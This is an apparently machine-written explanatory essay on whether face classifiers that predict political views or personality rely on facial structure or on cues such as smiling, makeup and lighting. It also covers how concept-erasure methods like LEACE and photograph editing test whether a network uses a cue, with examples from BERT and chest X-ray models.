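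Habitual expressions can also leave permanent marks. People who smile often may develop different wrinkles, which Kosinski and colleagues list among the ways political views could shape a face, along with diet, sunlight and alcohol. Such marks would be stable across photographs, but they are not inborn and do not involve bone. The participants had a median age of 22, so they had had little time to acquire them.

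The average colour of each person's cheeks and eyes, used as a measure of skin tone, also predicted almost nothing (r = .02). An average colour doesn't capture blemishes or texture, so this result can't rule out a difference in skin condition.

Body weight is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among the 274 white participants who reported their height and weight, body mass index correlated at −.12 with the corrected liberalism score, which was not statistically significant. If the correlation is real and the embedding captures body mass perfectly, body mass could account for (.12/.22)², or about 30 per cent, of the variation in political views that the readout explains. Adding body mass to the readout's predictions didn't improve them, but that would also happen if the readout already detected weight from the face. A better test would remove the part of the political score that body mass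 can predict, as the researchers did for gender, then refit the readout.

The clearest visible difference was that conservatives had slightly larger lower faces. Lower-face size relative to the distance between the pupils correlated at −.14 with the corrected liberalism score. Head tilt could produce this difference, as it could in the dating-site photographs. Kosinski and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each picture and its mirror image, which helps with heads turned to one side but not with heads tilted up or down.

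A rough calculation suggests that tilt isn't the whole explanation. Based on the reported correlation and spread, the average lower face should be about 3 per cent larger in the most conservative quarter of the sample than in the most liberal quarter. If the lower face is 6.5 cm tall and the bottom of the chin lies 1.5 cm further back than the base of the nose, average tilt would have to differ by about 8 degrees between these groups to produce the whole gap. The photographers checked that each chin faced the camera directly, so a difference that large should have been noticeable. A smaller difference in tilt could still contribute. However, the size of the lower face alone predicted political views much less well (r = .11) than the full readout did.

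Kosinski and colleagues also repeated the masking experiment from the 2018 study. The heat map highlighted the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. It is easier to interpret than a heat map of dating-site photographs, because lipstick, glasses and open smiles can no longer explain a highlighted area. Some ambiguity remains, because face wipes don't undo plucked eyebrows and a faint smile would show at the corners of the mouth.

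The sample came from one university and was mostly young and liberal. The researchers recorded ethnicity only as white or not white, but they got very similar results from white participants alone. The positive correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, given the confidence interval, but its size and causes are much less certain. The study concerned political orientation, so it can't settle whether facial structure predicts sexual orientation.

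Many researchers had attributed such predictions to self-presentation, demographics or image properties. Kosinski and colleagues call that conclusion premature, because studies of everyday photographs could not separate these influences from stable features. Others objected to the 2021 study because it resembled physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, which racists used to justify discrimination. Kosinski replied, as quoted in The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation*, that the lack of evidence for physiognomy's claims does not automatically make them all wrong. That is true, but it isn't evidence for any of them, and the laboratory correlation is a much better argument.

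### Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

Not all recent studies standardise the photographs. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) used LinkedIn photographs to score 96,000 business-school graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers report that these scores, which they call the Photo Big 5, predict school rank, pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does.

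The scores come from an updated version of a model that another group published in 2020. That group collected photographs and personality questionnaires from 12,447 volunteers. One neural network turned each photograph into an embedding, and another predicted the questionnaire scores from it. Correlations between predicted and reported traits ranged from .14 to .36. The group had asked for neutral expressions and no makeup, and discarded pictures with obvious emotion or strongly tilted heads. They still cautioned that slight expressions, makeup and camera angle might contribute to the predictions, and that they couldn't separate their effects from those of facial structure.

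LinkedIn photographs are not standardised. In a March 2025 draft that uses them, Guenzel and colleagues include an estimate of expression in their regressions, along with glasses, blur, apparent age, lighting adjustments and signs of digital editing, but they do not include makeup.

The controls considerably reduced the gaps in predicted pay. The researchers compared the fifth of men whose personality scores predicted the highest starting pay with the fifth whose scores predicted the lowest. The gap in predicted pay was 10.9 per cent after they allowed for graduation year and race, and fell to 4.6 per cent when they added attractiveness and the image controls. For women it fell from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent. The researchers added all these controls in one step, so attractiveness or apparent age may explain much of the fall. With further controls for age and school, the gaps were 4.3 per cent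 for men and 4.7 per cent for women. A data company estimated the pay figures from job title, employer, location and similar information.

### Do the scores change with the photograph?

Guenzel and colleagues also tested expression directly, using laboratory photographs of 65 people who posed with neutral, joyful and other expressions. For every trait, the variance between pictures of the same person was less than a third of the variance between people. They conclude that the model is stable whether or not someone smiles.

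That standard is lenient. Suppose half of each person's pictures show a smile and smiling raises everyone's extraversion score by the same amount. With four or five pictures per person, the increase could be as large as one standard deviation of the differences between people and still pass the test. The true effect may be much smaller, but the draft doesn't report how much the score changes on average when someone smiles.

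For 273 graduates, the researchers had both a LinkedIn photograph and one from a school directory, taken eight years earlier on average. They plotted the LinkedIn score against the directory score for each trait and found slopes between .57 and .69. This shows considerable consistency, though people who usually smile, wear glasses or use makeup may do so in both pictures.

The draft also reports slopes of .93 to .96 for lines forced to pass through zero. These figures say almost nothing about consistency. The scores average about .5 with a standard deviation of about .12, so if the two photographs' scores were completely unrelated, the slope would still be about

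.5² / (.5² + .12²) = .95

To address lighting, Guenzel and colleagues point out that the directory pictures are black and white (all of them according to one passage of the draft, many according to another). But removing colour doesn't remove shadows and highlights. The 2020 version of the model also converted every photograph to greyscale before analysing it. If the updated version does the same, using black-and-white pictures hardly tests it.

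The evidence on makeup is even weaker. In slides from 2025, Guenzel and colleagues state that makeup, haircut, clothing and expression have little or no effect on the results, but the slides include no measurements to support this.

The slides report an average correlation of .166 for men and .186 for women between the photograph scores and personality questionnaires that business-school students had completed. The photograph scores therefore explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores. The link between the photographs and pay may have little to do with personality as questionnaires measure it.

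A correct personality score can also come from a nuisance cue. *Résumé photograph and personality*, a 2017 paper, cites studies in which people who smiled in photographs tended to be more extraverted, and people in professional clothes more conscientious. *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, a Knowledge at Wharton article from the university of two of the researchers, also mentions that self-presentation in photographs can reflect personality. Predicting extraversion from a smile would be legitimate for some purposes, but it would not show that extraverts have different facial structure.

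### Critics and a demonstration

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, praised the paper, while Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* placed it in a line of discredited attempts to read character from faces. According to the Romanian news report *Un grup de cercetători susține că AI poate folosi o fotografie* (HotNews.ro), a 2024 academic paper had already listed the underlying personality model among about two dozen examples of pseudoscience presented as machine learning. Guenzel and colleagues replied that the model predicts how people describe their own personality, not how others judge them by their looks. This answers the suspicion that the model merely copies human stereotypes, but leaves open whether the predictions come from the face or from the way people present it.

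Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend using the scores to select employees. They object that doing so would judge people by features that are immutable or at least hard to alter. They also suggest that photographs may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires. Both points assume that the scores depend mainly on stable facial structure. If different lighting or a little makeup can change the scores, applicants could manipulate them easily, and employers would be selecting partly for better photographs.

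The most direct test is to change the photograph and score it again. In 2022, researchers and students at the University of Cambridge published an online demonstration in which a face's personality scores shift with lighting and glasses. They built their own model, so the demonstration can't show how much the Photo Big 5 would shift. Researchers could measure that the same way, by photographing the same people with and without makeup, under two kinds of light, and reporting the average change in each trait score.

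## How can one test whether a network uses a cue that it encodes?

To find out whether lighting or makeup affects a face classifier's score, researchers can change it in the photograph and run the classifier again. They can also leave the photograph unchanged and erase the cue from its embedding. Unlike a probe, both tests measure how the score changes. But they measure the effects of different changes, and can give opposite results for the same classifier.

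### Erasing a property from a language model

Much of the work on erasure concerns language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model needs a property for its task, it should do worse once that property is erased. They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and erased grammatical properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

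Their erasure method starts by training a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's internal representations. The researchers then remove the directions the probe uses from those representations. A new probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they train one, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common answer. They then pass the altered representations through the rest of BERT and count how often it still predicts the right word.

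Removing almost anything from a network can damage it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a separate check, they restored the erased property as an extra input and retrained the model's output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

The intact model predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. The table shows four of the six properties.

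| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

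A probe could identify where phrases start from BERT's representations with 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how important the property was for predicting words (rank correlation about .09). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result is a clear example of information that BERT encodes and doesn't need at that point.

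The control shows that the test in the bottom row provides little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs information about these relations because accuracy fell to 7 per cent without it. But removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, since BERT represents each word with only 768 numbers. When the model had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal left it with 4.7 per cent accuracy.

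### LEACE: erasing a cue in one step

Nora Belrose and colleagues replaced this series of removals with a single formula in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. For a face classifier, let x be the embedding of a photograph and z the cue, for example 1 if the person is smiling and 0 if not. Let μ be the average embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and c the list of covariances between each number in the embedding and the cue. LEACE replaces x with

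x′ = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The term cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) estimates, by linear regression, how far the cue is above its average in this photograph. LEACE subtracts the part of each number in the embedding that varies with this estimate. For a yes-or-no cue, this removes one dimension.

The covariance between the new embedding and the cue is

c − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹c) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c) = 0

For a yes-or-no cue, zero covariance means smiling and unsmiling photographs now have the same average embedding. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so its average output is also the same for both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the outputs within each group with their average can't raise the average loss. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear probe.

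The guarantee holds for the photographs used to calculate c and Σ. A trace of the cue may remain in new photographs, so an investigator should run a new probe on people who were not in the original set. A nonlinear probe may still find the cue, but this matters less for the Stanford readout, which is linear and could not use that information.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear adjustment with the same guarantee changes the embeddings less than LEACE, measured by average squared distance. When they repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older method removed 360, yet a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The older method did the most damage at BERT's sixth layer and LEACE at its eleventh, so the choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a network uses a property.

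Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of several larger language models. In one version of LLaMA, the loss on predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated the importance of part of speech.

Erasing a random direction is a weak control for erasing a single cue from a face embedding. In a 4,096-dimensional embedding, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the variation, so removing it will hardly ever make much difference to the network's output. A fairer control would be to erase another cue that is just as easy to decode and accounts for a similar share of the variation.

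The investigator also has to decide whether to refit the readout after erasing the cue. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, then used the embeddings to predict each person's profession. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between the rates at which it recognised men and women in the same profession fell from .198 to .084. After they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1 per cent, but the gap grew to .158. To learn what produced the Stanford scores, one would keep the original readout. Refitting, like Leuner's and Dawei Wang's retraining of classifiers on blurred pictures, shows how well the label can be predicted without the cue.

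### Editing the photograph

An editing test compares each photograph with a second version in which only the cue differs. The investigator computes both embeddings, applies the same readout to them, and averages the change in score over many people. If w holds the readout's weights and φ the embeddings, the change for one person is

w · (φ(edited) − φ(original))

Differences between people cancel, because each face serves as its own comparison.

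It is difficult to change the cue and nothing else. Multiplying every pixel by the same number changes a picture's brightness without moving the outline of the face, but it doesn't imitate a lamp at one side, whose shadows can make a nose look longer. Digital lipstick may spill over the edge of the lips and make them look fuller. A smile widens the mouth and lifts the cheeks, and adding one with image-generating software may also alter the jaw or the person's apparent age. Photographing the same person twice avoids the software's mistakes, but the head may move between pictures.

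In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues pasted the eyes, nose or lower face of one person into a photograph of another and blended the edges, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. This isolates a region of the face but not a single cue, because a pasted mouth brings its own shape, lipstick and expression. Pasting a person's smiling mouth into a neutral photograph of the same person would come closer to isolating expression, although the cheeks would still be neutral.

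Plesh and colleagues also edited embeddings directly. For pose, lighting and expression, they took photographs made under controlled conditions and subtracted the average embedding of the neutral ones from the average embedding of those with the attribute. They added the resulting direction to other people's embeddings and used a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures, to see what had changed. The same check could be useful for a classifier. If adding the "smile" direction also widens the jaw in the decoded face, the direction probably mixes smiling with jaw width, though the decoder may have contributed to the change.

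An investigator can estimate how much image-editing software distorts photographs by running them through it with no edit selected. If the classifier's score changes as much as it does when the software adds a smile, the smile is probably not responsible for the change.

The average change in score can also help show how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from the cue. Suppose that adding a smile lowers the score by half a standard deviation, and that 45 per cent of group 1 and 60 per cent of group 2 smile. Smiling then contributes 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 standard deviations to the average difference between the groups. An AUC of .81 corresponds to a total difference of about 1.24 standard deviations, so smiling would account for 6 per cent of it. The classifier would be sensitive to smiling but would get most of its accuracy from other cues.

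### Why the two tests can disagree

Erasure tests whether the score depends on the cue, while editing tests whether it is sensitive to the cue. The formula for LEACE shows why. After erasure, the score w · x becomes

w · x − (w · c) · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The product w · c is the covariance between the original score and the cue. If this covariance is zero, erasing the cue leaves every score unchanged, whatever the cue's weight in the readout.

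The table illustrates the difference using the earlier two-number embeddings, which consist of a jaw reading *s* and a smile reading *n*. Its values are for groups of equal size. The editing column shows how the score changes when the smile reading rises by 1 and the jaw reading stays the same.

| Case | Score change after editing | AUC before erasure | AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: smile unrelated to jaw or group | 0 | .76 | .76 |
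| B: groups differ in both, readings unrelated | 0.5 | .69 | .63 |
| C: smile is a suppressor | −0.94 | .81 | .81 |
| D: jaw difference accounts for smile difference | 0 | .76 | .70 |

The tests agree in Cases A and B. In Case C, LEACE turns the two readings into *s* − 0.6*n* and 0. The readout already computed a multiple of *s* − 0.6*n*, so its scores don't change, even though it gives the smile a large negative weight. An investigator who relied on erasure would wrongly conclude that smiling doesn't affect the score.

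Case D is the reverse. The readout uses only the jaw reading, so editing the smile reading has no effect. But people with wider jaws smile more, and LEACE removes everything that correlates with smiling, including part of the jaw reading. This leaves *s* − 0.69*n*, which separates the groups less well than *s* did. The score now also depends on the smile reading, so two people with the same jaw reading get different scores if one smiles more.

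The table's results for edited photographs hold only if smiling doesn't itself raise the jaw reading. If smiling does raise it, editing changes the score in Case D but not in Case C, which agrees with erasure. The two methods therefore disagree because of features that accompany the cue in a set of photographs but aren't caused by it.

The choice of photographs used to fit the eraser therefore also matters. Suppose an investigator calculates c from a collection in which everyone appears once smiling and once neutral. In this collection, wide-jawed people smile no more than others, so c contains only the effect of smiling on the embedding. If smiling changes only *n*, this eraser removes *n* and leaves *s* intact. With the original readout and photographs, it lowers the AUC in Case C from .81 to .76 and leaves Case D at .76. Erasure fitted to such matched photographs gives much the same information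 as editing, while erasure fitted to the dating photographs measures dependence among those photographs.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

A drop in accuracy after erasure is evidence about the cue only if the eraser removed the cue and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that erasers built from probes can fail this condition. They considered an embedding in which some numbers carry only the cue and identify it perfectly, while others carry only information about the main label. Even then, a probe for the cue may give weight to the label's numbers.

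A probe trained to detect a cue can also use information about the label, because common training methods are designed to leave a wide margin between the classes as well as classify the examples correctly. The examples closest to the boundary set the width of the margin. If the numbers that encode the label happen to separate those few examples, using these numbers widens the margin, so the probe gives them weight even though this doesn't make it more accurate. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two kinds of information, or removes some of the label's information along with the cue.

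Kumar and colleagues applied this kind of erasure to text classifiers that did not use the cue. The resulting classifiers either used the cue or were less accurate. An investigator who saw only the loss of accuracy would wrongly infer that the original classifier had relied on the cue.

Repeated removal can do even more harm when the cue correlates with everything useful. In Case D, the best probe for smiling uses only *n*, so the first round removes *n* and leaves the classifier's AUC unchanged at .76. But the jaw reading still predicts smiling, so a second probe uses it, and the second round removes *s* as well. With nothing left to use, the classifier's AUC falls to .5, whereas LEACE would leave it at .70.

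LEACE avoids the repeated removals, but it has the same difficulty in principle when the cue is associated with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this situation, no linear score can keep the information about the label while being unrelated to the cue both across the whole set and within each class. If one class smiles more, an accurate score will on average differ between smiling and unsmiling people even if it ignores smiles. LEACE forces those averages to be equal, so the score can stay informative about the label only if it differs between smiling and unsmiling members of the same class.

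He and colleagues studied X-rays in which a chest tube often accompanies pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors may treat with such a tube. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of images without a tube. Suppose a classifier ignores tubes and scores lungs with a pneumothorax one standard deviation higher, on average, than healthy lungs. It ranks a patient with a pneumothorax and a tube above a healthy patient without a tube 76 per cent of the time. By He and colleagues' formula, making the average scores equal for images with and without tubes would lower this to about 56 per cent. The drop would look like strong evidence that the classifier had been detecting tubes, even though it ignores them.

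They also tested erasure on 85 pairs of CelebA labels, using embeddings from four general-purpose image networks. In all four, after LEACE erased one label of a pair, that label could still be detected among images with the same value of the other label. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the within-class covariance between the embedding and the cue. On the chest-tube images, the variant restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE.

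The variant helps less in Case D, where jaw width and smiling are correlated within each group and across groups. It leaves *s* − 0.6*n*, which raises the AUC only from .70 to .71. A loss of accuracy would still not show that the original readout used the smile.

Canby and colleagues offer a way to grade an eraser before trusting its result, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the targeted property, and selectivity measures how far it leaves other properties alone. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean gives the overall reliability:

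reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An eraser that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An eraser with perfect completeness and a selectivity of .5 has a reliability of .67. A simple average would have given them .5 and .75, respectively.

To measure selectivity, researchers can train a separate probe for a property they did not target and see how much the intervention changes its predictions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a 2024 review, describes a trade-off in which more powerful interventions may remove the target property more completely but also alter other properties more. The trade-off is not always severe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes an intervention that achieved perfect completeness in tests on two language models and was more reliable than three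 alternatives in nearly all of those tests.

For a face embedding, an investigator could check completeness with new probes for smiling, and selectivity with probes for jaw shape, age and sex. Case D would do badly on selectivity because the jaw reading after LEACE has a correlation of only .77 with the original, so the lower AUC may come from damage to structure.

*Decodability is Not Causality* compares the features that a truthfulness probe reads in a language model with those that drive the model's output. It ranks the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing the shared features changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing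 random features changed 1 per cent.

The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features still changed 8.5 per cent. The researchers also checked that the model still gave a valid answer after each removal, because an intervention that breaks the model doesn't show which features it was using.

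Hu and colleagues note that later layers in a deep network can hide the effect of removing a cue by compensating for it. The Stanford readout has no later layers, and its weights are fixed after training, so erasure is easier to interpret there than in a language model, provided the investigator doesn't refit the readout.

### What chest X-rays show about use

Researchers have studied the difference between encoding and use with chest X-rays. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) cites a 2022 report by Judy Gichoya and colleagues that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. Clinicians can't see race in these images, and the signal is hard to trace to any one place. The finding raised the concern that networks trained to detect disease might use race as a shortcut. But it shows only that the images contain information about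 race, just as White's test showed only that VGG-Face encodes expression.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes linear probes for sex, age and race on the embeddings of a network trained on chest X-rays. The probes predicted these attributes more accurately than three radiologists who judged the same 480 images. This is also evidence that the network encodes the attributes, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them.

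In 2023, Ben Glocker and colleagues studied the disease classifiers themselves. According to Askari and Golnari, Glocker's group showed that these classifiers encode protected characteristics in ways related to differences in performance between groups. That is stronger evidence of use than decodability alone, but groups can also differ in how a disease looks or how often it occurs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* that Glocker's group did not test whether the encoded information drove the predictions.

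Also in 2023, Brown and colleagues came closer to an experiment by varying how strongly a network encoded age and checking whether its fairness changed. If the network becomes less fair as it encodes age more strongly, information about age probably contributes to the unfairness. However, training a network to encode age more or less strongly can also change its other features. The method therefore provides evidence about a family of networks, but only indirect evidence about a particular network already in use.

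In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared encoding with fairness across hospitals. Askari and Golnari cite this work for the finding that fairness gaps at one hospital may not carry over to another. So a link between encoding and unfairness in one hospital's images may reflect its patients as much as the network. Such a link, like a correlation between smiles and scores on one dating site, is evidence of dependence only in the images studied.

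Kim and colleagues measured the effect of erasure using 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients. They took embeddings from six frozen networks and removed one patient attribute at a time by predicting each embedding from the attribute and subtracting the prediction. They then refitted a logistic regression for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

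Removing the attributes that probes identified best did not lower performance the most. Probes identified sex with an AUC of .942, but removing it lowered the average AUC for the findings by less than .001. For race, restricted to Black and white patients, the probe's AUC was .83, and removal lowered the average by .0015. Heart failure was harder to identify, with a probe AUC of .774, but removing it lowered the average by .018, the largest drop among all 24 attributes.

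The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding was a much better guide to the AUC losses, explaining about half of their variation. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the attribute. The attributes also ranked nearly the same in all six networks, which suggests that the ranking comes mainly from the patients and their diseases.

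This pattern follows from the four cases. Erasure lowers the AUC in Cases B and D, where the groups differ in the cue, and leaves it unchanged in Cases A and C, where they don't. A large loss therefore indicates that the attribute and the finding are correlated, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was sensitive to the attribute itself. Kim and colleagues accept this limit for large losses, noting that the classifier may rely on other features that correlate with the attribute.

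A loss close to zero is also ambiguous, although Kim and colleagues read it as a sign that the attribute's linear signal doesn't contribute to the prediction. Men's hearts are larger than women's on average, so a classifier for enlarged hearts might use sex to decide what size is normal. If men and women in the sample had enlarged hearts equally often, sex would be a suppressor, as smiling is in Case C. Erasing sex would then cause no loss, even though the classifier had been using it. The result for sex rules out a large role as a direct predictor of these findings, but not a role as a suppressor.

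The erasure was linear, and a small neural network could still identify sex and race from the altered embeddings, with AUCs of .97 and .91. To check whether the remaining information affected the results, Kim and colleagues applied a nonlinear form of erasure to five attributes. Heart failure and age still had the largest effects, and sex and race the smallest.

They also tested whether erasure made the classifiers fairer. The AUC for a finding differed by .071 on average between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, and erasing race reduced this gap only to .070. Erasing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the overall AUC by .026 but did not narrow the gaps between the sexes or between age groups.

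Askari and Golnari obtained a different result for age. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of two networks, then trained new classifiers on the resulting embeddings. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labelled healthy. The gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network's embeddings and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other's. The AUC for detecting disease fell by only .01 to .02.

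The two results are compatible because they concern different measures of fairness. Suppose a classifier lowers the disease score of every patient under 40 by the same amount because disease is rarer at that age. The AUC within this age group doesn't change, but if all patients share one threshold, more of the group's sick patients fall below it. Erasing age can therefore reduce underdiagnosis without changing the AUC within each group.

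Askari and Golnari's result is good evidence that information about age, or something closely associated with it, contributed to the difference in errors. It doesn't isolate age, because they erased three attributes at once. The erasure was also far from complete. In one network, a linear probe for sex still reached an AUC of .683, possibly because they fitted LEACE to single X-rays and the probe to each patient's average. A nonlinear probe reached .994, almost as high as before the erasure. Their new classifiers were small neural networks, which could have used remaining information that a linear readout can't.

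Editing the image could test sensitivity more directly, but no one can change a patient's sex or age in an X-ray without changing the anatomy. A chest tube is easier to edit, because software could paint it out without altering the lung much. Lighting and makeup in a face photograph are also easier, because a photographer can change them while the bones of the face stay the same. Researchers can therefore test whether a face classifier responds to them without relying on erasure.
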